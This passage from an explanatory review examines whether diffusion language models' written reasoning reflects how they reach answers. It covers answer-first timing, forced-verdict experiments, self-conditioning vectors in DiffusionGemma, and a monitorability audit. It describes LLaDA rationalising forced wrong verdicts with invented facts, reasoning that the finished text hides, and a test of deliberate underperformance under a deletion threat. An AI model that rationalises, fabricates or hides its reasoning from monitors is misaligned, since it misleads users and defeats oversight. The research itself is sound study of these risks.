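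With the shorter blocks, nearly all the text before the answer was also final when the model chose its letter. These records don't show how much of the later timing comes from that text and how much from the gap in the log. Li and colleagues avoided the gap by tracking the best guess at every position while LLaDA worked in blocks of 32. They still found only 24 per cent of right answers by halfway, so on word problems the gap probably doesn't explain all of the delay. The shorter blocks also reduced the share of outputs with a usable answer from 100 to 91.6 per cent, and overall accuracy from 41.9 to 39.8 per cent.

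### Why the timings differ

Difficulty explains part of the variation. Answers that need little computation, like the sum of three small numbers, can settle within a few steps and still be right. This is consistent with the prediction that a model can settle an answer early if it can compute it in one pass. The nested formula doesn't test the other half of the prediction, because LLaDA almost never solved it.

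But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Yeom and colleagues found far more early answers on hard problems than on easy ones. They call an output answer-first if the model commits to the answer before it commits to the median token of the reasoning displayed ahead of it. With a canvas of 512 tokens and no restriction on order, 15.9 per cent of LLaDA's outputs were answer-first on GSM8K and 73.9 per cent on the competition problems of MATH-500. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the GSM8K prompt raised the share to 24.5 per cent, so asking for reasoning does not guarantee that the reasoning comes first.

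On MATH-500, LLaDA typically wrote 80 per cent of its reasoning after settling its answer when the canvas had 256 positions, but only 2 per cent when it had 1,024 positions for the same problems. In many outputs on the shorter canvas, LLaDA settled the answer early and then filled the remaining space. A figure for how often a model answers first therefore means little without the canvas length.

A model's training history also affects when it settles its answer. At every canvas length, Dream wrote at most 2 per cent of its reasoning after the answer. This is consistent with its large drop in accuracy when Yu and colleagues asked for the answer first, since a model that tends to write from top to bottom will settle its answer early or late depending on where the answer comes on the page. Nemotron, an Nvidia model that can write either left to right or by diffusion, behaves similarly. On the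 three sets of image questions, Kim and Choi found that the correlation between a token's place on the page and the time it committed was 0.66 to 0.93 for Nemotron, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for LaViDa.

The output format can override this habit. When Yeom and colleagues reserved one position for a letter answer, Dream filled it after less than 1 per cent of the steps, compared with 42 per cent in its ordinary answers to MATH-500. The comparison is rough because the task also changed, but the result is consistent with the effect of the cue "Answer:" on LLaDA. It also makes LaViDa's very early answers less surprising, since those were single letters too.

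An overseer can change some of these conditions by choosing shorter blocks or a longer canvas, but neither ensures that the model uses the reasoning it wrote before committing to an answer. Blocks that are too large can hurt accuracy. On a canvas of 128 tokens, LLaDA solved 71.3 per cent of GSM8K problems with blocks of 32 tokens and 33.1 per cent with a single block. Developers therefore have a practical reason to restrict the order in which the model generates tokens, even if they don't care about transparency.

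### From timing to causes

If LLaDA's logs show that a word was fixed after the answer, that word can't have influenced the answer. The logs don't show whether the model guessed the answer or calculated it, because each step is a full pass through the network with the whole question as input, and the calculation could happen within a pass.

Repeated runs give some indication. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, ran versions of LLaDA and Dream 20 times on each of 400 questions, for 32,000 runs in total. If S(t) is the share of the scored output that has reached its final form by time t, with the whole run lasting from 0 to 1, then

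$$C=\int_0^1 S(t)\,dt$$

measures how early the output settled. A one-token answer that settles a fifth of the way through scores 0.8. Where C was high, the 20 runs almost always agreed on the answer, so early answers are rarely the result of a random draw that the program then locked in. Agreement doesn't make them correct, though, and the runs sometimes agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. On GSM8K alone, the link between early settling and agreement was not statistically significant.

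Looking inside the network has added little so far. In *Fast & Faithful*, Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde trained probes on LLaDA's activations at each of 64 steps on GSM8K. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with 63.9 per cent accuracy in the first half of the run and 83.5 per cent at the last step. The early figure is barely better than always predicting failure, which would have been right about 60 per cent of the time because the model solved only 39.7 per cent of the problems. Probes for the numerical answer itself failed at every step, but that may only mean that the network doesn't store numbers in a form such simple probes can read.

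*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates four things that are easy to confuse: when a guess stops changing, when a probe can recover a piece of information, how certain the model is, and how much accuracy falls if someone disturbs the run at a given step. Only the last requires intervening in the run. Kim and Choi's logs record when guesses stop changing, and they also tested the effect of removing the image while leaving the text on the canvas unchanged. Nemotron's answers stabilised between steps 11 and 15 on average, but the image affected its predictions most between steps 25 and 31. The model was evidently still using the image for its explanation after its choice of letter had settled.

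DiffusionGemma can replace tokens it has already written, and Engels and colleagues describe cases where it reasons out of chronological order.

Even if a log shows that all the reasoning committed before the answer, that doesn't prove the answer depends on the reasoning. The model could have derived both from the question, and might have given the same answer with any explanation. Researchers can test this only by intervening, for instance by holding the answer back or forcing an answer onto the canvas. In the robe example, the working "2 / 2 = 1" might have had no effect on the final answer of 3 even if it had come first.

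## Experiments that change the order of answer and reasoning

A diffusion model can fill in any part of its canvas given any other part. Researchers can therefore insert an answer before the model starts, keep the answer blank until the reasoning is written, or replace the reasoning and have the model generate its answer again.

### Fact checking with a delayed or forced verdict

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested LLaDA on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence, verdicts and justifications written by people. Given a claim and the evidence, the model had to write a verdict ("True" or "False") and a justification. The output was 64 tokens long, with about 48 for the justification, because in longer outputs the justification often revealed the verdict.

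LLaDA got 86.2 per cent of the verdicts right when the prompt asked for the verdict first and 89.0 per cent when it asked for the justification first. In both cases it settled the verdict within the first few denoising steps. Devasier then stopped the model from committing to a verdict until it had written a certain share of the justification:

| Justification written before the verdict | Correct verdicts |
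|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The shortest delay did no harm, probably because the first 10 to 16 tokens were mostly the brackets and field names of the output format. With longer delays, the model often had the right verdict as its best guess but dropped it as the justification grew. Devasier calls this refinement drift.

In a second experiment, Devasier put the wrong verdict in LLaDA's output and had the model write a justification around it. Another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged the justifications. In 44 per cent of cases the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one, so a reader could have noticed the mismatch. In the other 56 per cent LLaDA rationalised the wrong verdict, with faulty logic (37 per cent), invented facts (13 per cent) or some other failure (6 per cent). In one case, LLaDA was given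 the true claim that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but didn't include the date, and LLaDA wrote that the real date was September 26.

Finally, Devasier put these corrupted justifications on the canvas, masked words that gave away the verdict, such as "true" and "refuted", and had LLaDA fill in only the verdict. It was right 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.1 per cent with the human justifications. Devasier concludes that the verdict strongly depends on the quality of the justification.

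The 57.3 per cent is an average of 17.2 per cent on true claims and 73.4 per cent on false ones, so LLaDA answered "False" for about 83 per cent of the true claims and 73 per cent of the false ones. Devasier suggests two reasons: masking removes most of the words that mark a supportive justification but leaves words like "hoax", and the model may have learned that claims under scrutiny are usually false. The justifications misled the model about true claims, but the score also reflects a general bias towards "False".

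That bias may also explain some of the damage from delay. If s is the share of true claims, the three figures imply

$$17.2\,s+73.4\,(1-s)=57.3,\qquad s\approx 0.29$$

so a model that always answered "False" would be right about 71 per cent of the time. With the longest delay, LLaDA was right 71.9 per cent of the time. Devasier reports only overall accuracy for the delayed verdicts, so it isn't clear whether errors in the justification led the model astray or whether it increasingly fell back on "False".

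Forcing a correct answer can also improve the reasoning. In *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) put the right answers to GSM8K problems on the canvas and let LLaDA fill in the steps. In one problem, someone runs for 20 minutes at 6 miles per hour and then walks for 30 minutes at 2 miles per hour. On its own, LLaDA had miscalculated the walk as 2 miles, but it got the correct 1 mile when the total of 3 miles was already in place. Training LLaDA's base version on such solutions raised its accuracy by 14.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 13.4 points from training on human solutions.

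A model can therefore write sound reasoning after the answer. Here, though, the researchers supplied the answer, so the reasoning is not a record of how the model found it.

### Arithmetic with a delayed answer

Yeom and colleagues measure the order of answer and reasoning with a quantity they call the order gap:

$$g=t^*-\tau$$

Here t* is the median time at which the answer's tokens commit, and τ is the median time for the reasoning displayed before it, both as fractions of the run. The gap is g = t* − τ, and a negative gap means the output is answer-first. On MATH-500, with a 512-token canvas and one token per step, LLaDA's typical values were t* = 0.229 and τ = 0.501, so g = −0.272. The median answer token typically committed about 139 steps before the median reasoning token.

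To find out whether this order costs accuracy, they let the model predict the whole canvas as usual but commit only tokens within 16 positions of the leftmost blank. On 1,069 GSM8K problems, this raised accuracy from 76.9 to 82.5 per cent. When they added "Let's think step by step", which makes answer-first outputs more common, accuracy fell to 74.3 per cent in free order but was 83.2 per cent under the restriction. The restriction corrected 59.5 per cent of the wrong answers that had been answer-first, and only 16.4 per cent of the others. (These two rates are for the prompt without the extra sentence.)

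On MATH-500, the benefit depended on how much reasoning LLaDA would otherwise have filled in after its answer:

| Canvas length | Reasoning committed after the answer in free order | Accuracy gain from the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 points |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 points |
| 768 | 46% | 1.2 points |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 points |

The restriction must do more than prevent the model from writing after its answer, because Dream wrote almost nothing after its answer even without the restriction, yet still gained 2.4 to 5.3 points. Delaying the answer further doesn't keep improving accuracy. When Yeom and colleagues varied how far from the leftmost blank tokens could commit, the answer's timing changed, but accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall.

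The restriction changes the order of every token, so it can't isolate the effect of the answer's timing. To test that effect, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions. The canvas had 280 blanks for reasoning, followed by "Final answer:" and a single blank for the letter. In one condition, they blocked the answer blank until step 140, about halfway through the run. In the other, they blocked a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have filled in at almost the same time as the answer. If any early disruption improved the result, both delays should help equally.

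| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped more than delaying the other token in all three models. In LLaDA-8B, it corrected 4.5 per cent of the answers and changed 1.2 per cent from right to wrong. Dream gained far more, but Yeom and colleagues can't explain why its score was so low to begin with, given that it does better than LLaDA-8B on MATH-500. The comparison doesn't prove that the answer matters because it is the conclusion. The answer may just be a more influential token than the other one, and they suggest repeating the test with other influential tokens.

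### Why delay hurts fact checking and helps arithmetic

The two results conflict, even though both used LLaDA-8B. When the answer was held back until about halfway, the model's accuracy fell from 86.2 to 79.2 per cent in fact checking and rose from 86.7 to 90.0 per cent in arithmetic. The starting accuracies were nearly the same, so the difference can't be that one task left more room for improvement.

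Task difficulty could explain part of the difference. The title of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) states the general idea that difficulty shapes the causal role of written reasoning. Devasier attributes the early verdicts to the low complexity of the task, since the prompt already contains the evidence. But if a question is easy enough to answer in one pass, delaying the verdict should make no difference, and here it lowered the score by 7 points. The kind of task may matter more. In arithmetic, the next step can use a written intermediate result, whereas a justification that mostly restates the evidence adds little the model doesn't already have and can still introduce mistakes.

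The justification is also much shorter than the arithmetic, at about 48 tokens compared with 280. A model may not be able to weigh conflicting evidence properly in 48 tokens. In the MATH-500 tests, restricting the order helped more when the canvas was short, which counts against the idea that delaying the answer is harmful whenever space is short. But the shortest of those canvases was still four times as long as the whole fact-checking output.

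The quality of the generated reasoning is the explanation with the most direct support, because LLaDA's verdicts were much better with human justifications than with corrupted ones. But the corrupted justifications came from forced wrong verdicts. The justifications LLaDA wrote while its verdict was delayed may have been better, and Devasier didn't grade them separately.

The data therefore rule out starting accuracy as the explanation but can't separate the effects of the kind of task, the length of the reasoning and its quality, since all three may differ between the experiments. Running the arithmetic test with 48 tokens for reasoning would show how much length matters. Grading the justifications that LLaDA writes during the delay would measure their quality. Disruption from the delay itself is a less likely cause, because delaying a reasoning token hardly changed accuracy in arithmetic.

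Changing the order can also reduce accuracy without making the answers worse. When Kim and Choi used short blocks with LaViDa, its overall accuracy on V*Bench fell slightly because more outputs lacked a usable answer. Among the outputs that had one, accuracy rose from 41.9 to 43.4 per cent.

### What free order costs

If a model can choose its own order, it can put off the difficult parts. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, compared LLaDA's usual confidence rule with strict left-to-right writing by the same model. They measured how many problems it solved in one attempt, and how many it solved at least once in 128 attempts:

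| Problems | One attempt, confident first | One attempt, left to right | 128 attempts, confident first | 128 attempts, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| MATH-500 | 30.4% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.7% | 34.9% | 67.1% | 78.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 40.5% | 34.5% | 67.1% | 83.0% |

The confidence rule is better for a single attempt but finds fewer different solutions. With 1,024 attempts on HumanEval, LLaDA solved 21.3 per cent of the problems only when writing left to right, and 0.6 per cent only with the confidence rule.

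Ni and colleagues trace this to words like "Therefore" and "Since", where the reasoning could go several ways. The model's uncertainty is high at these words, so it fills in easier tokens first. By the time it returns to them, the text on both sides leaves little choice. The model's uncertainty at these words was much lower than when it wrote from left to right.

This matters for transparency because readers take "therefore" to mean that the second statement follows from the first. If both statements were already on the canvas, the model added the word afterward to connect them. This doesn't show that the final answer was already fixed, since these runs used blocks of 32 tokens and the model could rearrange only a sentence or two at a time.

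Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Reasoning*, describe a more general conflict between filling in many positions at once and reasoning in steps that depend on each other. On simple problems, the models they studied produced over 47 per cent of their answers within the first 30 per cent of steps. On harder problems, the models wrote in an order closer to left to right. Prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy. LLaDA's fell from 75.4 to 73.5 per cent on GSM8K and from 48.0 to 35.6 per cent on BigGSM, a harder set of word problems.

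Chen and colleagues blame the mismatch between sequential instructions and a parallel design. Experiments by Yeom and colleagues suggest that the order in which the model commits to its output is at least partly responsible, because the same kind of instruction did no harm on GSM8K once the model had to write roughly from left to right.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) gives the clearest example of confidence leading to the wrong order. It tests addition, where the right order is known. In 2457 + 1543, the last column adds up to 10, so it carries a 1. The next two columns each add up to 9, so they pass the 1 along, and the first digit becomes 4 instead of 3. The answer is 4000. A model that fills in the first digit early, looking only at 2 + 1, will write 3.

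LLaDA's base version made this kind of mistake on long sums. In 200 additions where a carry, or its absence, passed through 28 columns, it got 8.5 per cent wrong when it first committed the digits it gave the highest probability, and none wrong when it started with the last digit. In 15 of the 17 failures, the digit just beyond those columns was wrong. The model committed these wrong digits with an average probability of 0.96, while about half of the 28 columns were still blank.

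The model can work out each digit in these sums from the one before. In 4000, for example, the 0 below 4 + 5 shows that a carry came in and must go on to the next column. The same network solved every sum when it could use the digits in this order, but failed on some when it couldn't.

Training can make the problem worse. Kim and No trained small models to add 32-digit numbers. On the sums with the longest chains, a model trained on random masks failed 0.8 per cent of the time, and one trained on canvases filled in by order of confidence failed 9.2 per cent of the time. Both solved every sum when they started with the last digit. A model trained with a method that gave more weight to tokens it already found easy failed on 97 per cent of these sums, and changing the order hardly helped.

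Free order can help on some tasks. In sudoku, a model that first filled in the cells it was most confident about got 62.9 per cent of the blank cells right, compared with 56.5 per cent in random order and about 58 per cent in orders taken from conventional solvers. In these puzzles, a digit the model is confident about often narrows down the others, and no fixed direction suits every puzzle.

### Early answers that reasoning can still change

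The strongest evidence that diffusion models use the reasoning on their canvas comes from Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*. They gave Dream, LLaDA and a related model, iLLaDA, 150 multiple-choice questions that require combining several facts. The models started without the necessary evidence, which the researchers wrote onto the canvas at step 20 of 32. Four steps later, they masked either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning, and let the model fill in the masked text.

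With correct evidence, the models got 41.3 per cent right when the researchers masked nothing, 55.6 per cent when they masked only the answer, and 96.7 per cent when they masked the reasoning as well. Without evidence, the models got only 33.6 per cent right after both were masked, so a second try alone doesn't explain the improvement. When only the answer was masked, the old reasoning often led the models back to their original answers.

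Liao and Li also swapped in reasoning that the same model had written for the same question under opposite evidence. This moved the answers 28.3 percentage points further towards the other conclusion than the same tokens did in shuffled order, so the effect depends on the meaning of the reasoning and not just on which words it contains. But the effect varies between models. When the models had to write short answers instead of choosing a letter, masking the reasoning as well still helped LLaDA by 46 points and iLLaDA by 63 relative to runs without evidence, but helped Dream by only 1 point.

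A model can therefore form an answer early and still be influenced by its reasoning. LLaDA can reach an answer within a few steps, then change it while generating the justification if the answer tokens haven't been committed. Whether the reasoning contributes to an answer depends partly on the program that decides when to commit each token. Left-to-right models can behave similarly. Cox and colleagues could predict Qwen's answers in advance, yet misleading reasoning could still change them.

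Neither kind of test is enough by itself to establish faithfulness. If researchers replace the reasoning and the answer changes, the model can rely on such text, but it may not have done so in the original output. Researchers can use a log to rule out any effect from text written after the answer was fixed, but not to tell whether that text would have mattered if the answer had still been open. To show that the reasoning helped produce a particular answer, they need to know both that the answer was still open and that different reasoning would have changed it.

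Delaying the answer gives the reasoning a chance to influence it, but doesn't make the answer correct. In fact checking, the longest delay lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 14 percentage points, so an operator might have to choose between more accurate verdicts with justifications written afterwards and less accurate verdicts that the justifications helped determine. The arithmetic test showed no such trade-off, but delaying the answer until half of the reasoning was available changed LLaDA-8B's choice on only 7.2 per cent of the questions.

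## A transparency audit of a released diffusion model

Unlike LLaDA and Dream, DiffusionGemma passes both tokens and a list of numbers for each position from one denoising step to the next. People can't read these numbers directly. Google DeepMind released the model for anyone to download in June 2026. That month, Engels and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, published an audit comparing its transparency with that of Gemma 4, the left-to-right model it comes from. Some of them helped build DiffusionGemma.

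### How the model passes on its drafts

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains how the developers retrained Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has about 25 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion per token. The model first learned to repair blocks of 256 tokens in which random tokens had replaced some of the originals. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good outputs while training the model to finish in fewer steps.

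A canvas has 256 positions and starts out as random tokens. Each denoising step goes as follows:

1. The network reads the prompt, the canvas and the vectors (lists of numbers) from the previous step. For every position, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
2. The program draws a token for each position from these probabilities. It ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is sure of one token.
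3. Starting with the most certain position, it accepts tokens until the entropies of those it has accepted add up to more than 0.1. It fills all other positions with new random tokens.
4. It turns the probabilities into new vectors and passes them on along with the canvas.

With entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 1.20, for example, the program accepts four tokens. The first three add up to 0.09, which leaves room for the fourth but not the fifth. The program selects again at every step, so it can drop a token it accepted earlier. The run ends when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the model's best guesses haven't changed since the previous step, or after 48 steps at the latest. The average run takes about 12 steps.

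The technique of feeding predictions back as vectors is called self-conditioning. Engels and colleagues write the vectors after step t as

$$S^t=\mathrm{softmax}(\ell^t/\tau_t)\,W_E$$

Softmax turns ℓ, the network's scores for all tokens, into probabilities. The temperature τ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during the run, which concentrates the probabilities on the highest-scoring tokens. W_E holds each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network's input. Each vector is therefore an average of all the embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A small extra network processes the vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas.

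Suppose the embedding of "8" is (1, 0) and the embedding of "9" is (0, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The canvas can show only one of the two digits, but the vector is (0.4, 0.6), so the next step can take into account that 8 was a close second. The vector also preserves guesses that the program rejects, which LLaDA would lose, so it may still contain the guess for a position where the canvas shows a random token.

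For longer outputs, the program runs the finished canvas through the network once more from left to right and adds it to the prompt. It then starts a new canvas of random tokens and sets the vectors to zero. The model can read earlier canvases but not change them, so it can write out of order only within a canvas. An output of 1,000 tokens consists of four canvases written in order.

### Readable states and understandable reasoning

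Engels and colleagues divide transparency into two parts. Variable transparency is whether people can understand snapshots of the model's computation. Algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. For example, a canvas on which the answer changes from 8 to 7 for no visible reason has variable transparency but not algorithmic transparency.

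They started with variable transparency and calculated the opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable state. These are upper limits for a text of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

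The last row is the worst case, in which the computation runs for all 48 steps with nothing readable interrupting it. Both DiffusionGemma figures fit the formula 11,136 plus 12,435 per step. By that formula, a typical run of 12 to 16 steps would have a depth of 160,000 to 210,000, or about 8 to 10 times that of Gemma 4.

The ratios are approximate because the software that calculates the limits counts a sorting operation that makes these models run efficiently but adds nothing to their reasoning. This is probably why Gemma 4 26B A4B comes out deeper than the larger Gemma 4 31B, at 13,750. Still, the gap between 1.1 and 28.6 is too large for such details to matter, and it depends entirely on whether the vectors count as readable.

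### What the vectors contain

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the vectors' information the model needs by removing most of it. At every position and step, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model did as well as usual on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science when they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability of at least 3 per cent. But the kept tokens retained their exact probabilities, so the vectors still carried more information than a list of words.

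Scores tended to fall under stricter limits. In August 2026, other researchers repeated the test and found that the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The technical report lists the same kind of repetition as an occasional fault of running so few steps. When the researchers allowed up to 96 steps and made the program accept tokens more cautiously, the model did well even with only the likeliest token kept. So the model can do well on these problems without the other tokens in its vectors, but this doesn't prove that it doesn't use them at its normal, faster settings.

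Engels and colleagues also checked what the likely tokens were. They ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sorted the tokens at each step into five groups:

- the token that ended up at that position
- a token that ended up within ten positions of it
- a token similar to the final one at that position
- a token similar to a final one nearby
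- anything else

With the 3 per cent threshold, more than 85 per cent of the tokens belonged to one of the first four groups, even at the first steps. The vectors therefore seem to contain mostly predictions of the text the model is about to write. When the researchers instead took the eight most likely tokens, many fell into the last group, especially late in the run. By then one token has nearly all the probability, so the other seven are close to noise. But the researchers couldn't rule out that such tokens carry hidden reasoning, so the case that the vectors are readable depends on the 3 per cent threshold.

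The groups are defined broadly. A token counts as similar if it is among the 50 nearest neighbours of a final token at any of 21 positions, so common words will often match by chance. Digits are probably near neighbours of each other too. If so, a 9 that later becomes an 8 would count as similar to the final token, although an overseer would want to know about that kind of change.

### Computing with the second choice

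The August follow-up also looked for cases where the model calculates with tokens that aren't its first choice. The researchers asked the model to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It usually wrote G and J. Partway through a run, they added some probability for H at the first position but left G as the most likely letter. One step later, the model's answer changed from J to K, the letter three places after H. A log of the most likely tokens would have shown G followed by K, with nothing to explain the mismatch.

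When the researchers added several letters at once, the matching answers all gained probability more often than expected by chance. The model can evidently do this calculation on several candidates in parallel. The effect didn't appear with multiplication or absolute values. Moving three places along the alphabet may be a special case, because a network can do it with one simple operation that works equally well on a mixture of letters.

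In that experiment, the researchers had added the extra letters themselves. To see whether the model uses second choices without such help, they asked it for a sentence that reads the same word by word in both directions. For the first few steps the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", while the probability of "All for one and one for all" rose from almost nothing until that sentence replaced the first. When the researchers kept removing the second sentence's probability from the vectors, the switch didn't happen. Only the second sentence reads the same in both directions, so the model reached a correct answer through an option that it had initially given a lower probability.

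The finding that the most likely token is enough holds for average scores on standard tests, but in some outputs the second most likely token affects the result. In both examples, people could read the alternatives as ordinary letters and words once they looked at the probabilities. The researchers found no case in which the vectors carried reasoning that nobody could interpret.

### Whether that makes the vectors readable

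Under the stricter standard of Sheffield and colleagues, DiffusionGemma's intermediate states are not readable and every denoising step adds to its depth, because self-conditioning feeds a blend of candidate tokens back into the model. Such blends do not appear in human text, so learning to predict that text does not teach a model to treat them as language.

Keeping only the most likely token in each vector would probably not satisfy Sheffield and colleagues either. The model would still add that token's processed embedding to the embedding of the token on the canvas, and they also reject sums of several tokens' embeddings. To meet their standard, the model would have to work without the vectors.

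Sheffield and colleagues know of the audit and consider this kind of work worthwhile. But they doubt that examining a model's internals can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect it to work less well as models grow. Neither team disputes the measurements. The audit examined what this model's vectors contain after training, whereas the standard is about what a design allows.

For DiffusionGemma as released, the audit is the better guide because it tested the actual model. Its result may not hold for another model with the same design. Engels and colleagues warn that different training, such as extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome, could make the vectors much harder to read. They also say their argument isn't conclusive, since ordinary written reasoning can already mislead and the label "interpretable" could make hidden reasoning in the vectors look harmless.

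The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* overstates the audit's result by citing it as evidence that the vectors preserve the model's algorithmic transparency. The tests on the vectors concern variable transparency instead. Engels and colleagues consider algorithmic transparency harder to achieve in diffusion models than in left-to-right ones, because every token on the canvas can change at every step.

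### Monitoring the finished text

The audit also used tests by Guan and colleagues (2025) to compare how well a monitor can judge DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 from their reasoning and answers. Some of these tests add a hint or the user's opinion to the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that this influenced the answer. Others use problems that can only be solved with certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. The two models got similar scores.

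This result covers only six of the twelve sets of questions. The researchers left out five because at least one model reacted too little to the change in the prompt, and a sixth because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The omitted sets include the two that test for deliberate deception, so the comparison doesn't show whether a monitor would catch DiffusionGemma deceiving someone. In one of these, the model has a reason to give wrong answers on purpose, under a prompt in which it will be deleted if it shows dangerous knowledge. In the other, it can pretend to have read a chart that isn't there.

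DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every set. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning should have been harder to monitor.

A more serious limit is that the outputs ran over many canvases. From one canvas to the next, DiffusionGemma works much like a left-to-right model, because each new canvas builds on finished text that a monitor can also read. An answer can settle before the steps displayed ahead of it only within a canvas, and these tests can't isolate that case. Engels and colleagues say that monitorability could be much lower on a single canvas, and suggest new tests with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning. This will matter more if future models can fit a long argument on one canvas.

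A monitor could also read the intermediate guesses, but this would take a lot of compute. With 12 steps per canvas, even one guess per position at each step would give it 3,072 tokens to read for every 256 in the output. Probes may need less compute. In the August follow-up, probes that the researchers had trained on Gemma 4 to recognise 56 concepts mostly worked on DiffusionGemma too, so overseers may be able to keep some of the tools they developed for left-to-right models.

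### What happens on the canvas

To study algorithmic transparency, Engels and colleagues followed individual outputs step by step. The simplest example concerns only form. They asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences. After a single step, the model was almost certain that everything beyond position 55 would be padding, although it hadn't yet decided on most of the words. The final text was 50 tokens long. If p is the probability of padding at position i after step t, the length the model expects is

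$$\mathbb{E}_t[L]=\sum_i\left(1-p_t^{(i)}\right)$$

On a canvas of four positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, the estimated length is 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.3 tokens. When the researchers asked for different numbers of sentences, the estimate was close to the final length after one step and almost exact after a few.

Another prompt was to count the square numbers between 400 and 800, giving the answer before the reasoning. At step 3, the model's predictions were split between a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer, with 12 the most likely two-digit candidate. A two-digit answer would shift the rest of the sentence one position later, so the canvas held two competing drafts of the whole sentence. By step 4, the most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model worked out the square roots of 400 and 800, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence.

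Engels and colleagues treat the 9 as a mistake that the reasoning corrected. But there are nine squares from 20² = 400 to 28² = 784, and eight only if 400 doesn't count as "between", so the model may have reinterpreted the question rather than corrected its arithmetic. Either way, the answer changed as the reasoning developed, which suggests that the reasoning affected it. To confirm this, someone would have to alter the reasoning on the canvas and see whether the answer still became 8.

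The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives a similar example without that ambiguity. The prompt again asks for the answer first, this time to

$$7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2=-25$$

Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the problem, reached a contradiction and added a correction, leaving the original mistake visible in its output. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25, finishing in five steps. Its finished text is better, but gives the reader less information about how the model got there, because its wrong guesses can be seen only if someone saved the drafts.

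The model doesn't always make such corrections. Sometimes it settles on an answer before the reasoning is ready and then can't change it. This is common when a different answer would shift all the text after it, but it also happens when no text would have to move.

In programming tasks, DiffusionGemma often writes the basic structure of the code first. When asked for a function to find a certain stretch of a list, it wrote the function's name and the markers around the code, then the main loop, and then the variables and comments that appear above it. The comments explained code that already existed, so a reader would be wrong to treat them as the plan behind it. They can still be accurate, and human programmers often work in the same order.

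The model also often predicts a word before it determines the word's position. When it wrote a function to check for balanced brackets, the word "bracket" was likely at a cluster of positions in the description before the model settled on one. This didn't happen when the model had to continue a sequence of numbers in which each depends on the previous one, because it couldn't predict the later numbers before the earlier ones. The competing drafts in the squares example likewise differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues suspected that the model could also hold two drafts with different meanings but found no convincing case, though the two sentences in the August follow-up look like one.

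A number puzzle gives the clearest example of what someone who reads only the final text can miss. DiffusionGemma had to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. In a simple version that starts with 1 and 2 and adds the previous two terms to get the next, the output would be 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8. The model often solved such puzzles by writing the 3, using it to work out the next terms, and replacing it with "Gold" once those had settled. The finished text therefore omits a step that the model apparently relied on, but the 3 appeared as an ordinary digit in earlier drafts, so anyone who had saved them could find it.

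### How common this is

Engels and colleagues chose these examples because they were interesting, and leave open how often such behaviour occurs. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) partly answer this question in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* by measuring the order in which DiffusionGemma first accepts its tokens. They scored how closely this order matched reading order in 100 outputs for each of six kinds of task. A score of 1 means the order was strictly left to right, and 0 means it had no relation to reading order. A program that filled blocks of 16 tokens in sequence would score about 0.95 on most of these tasks.

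DiffusionGemma scored between 0.43 and 0.60 on mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, so it leans towards reading order but often departs from it. For data in a fixed format, the score was −0.04, so position made practically no difference. On most tasks the program accepted 13 to 26 tokens at once, and the record can't show the order in which the model worked them out.

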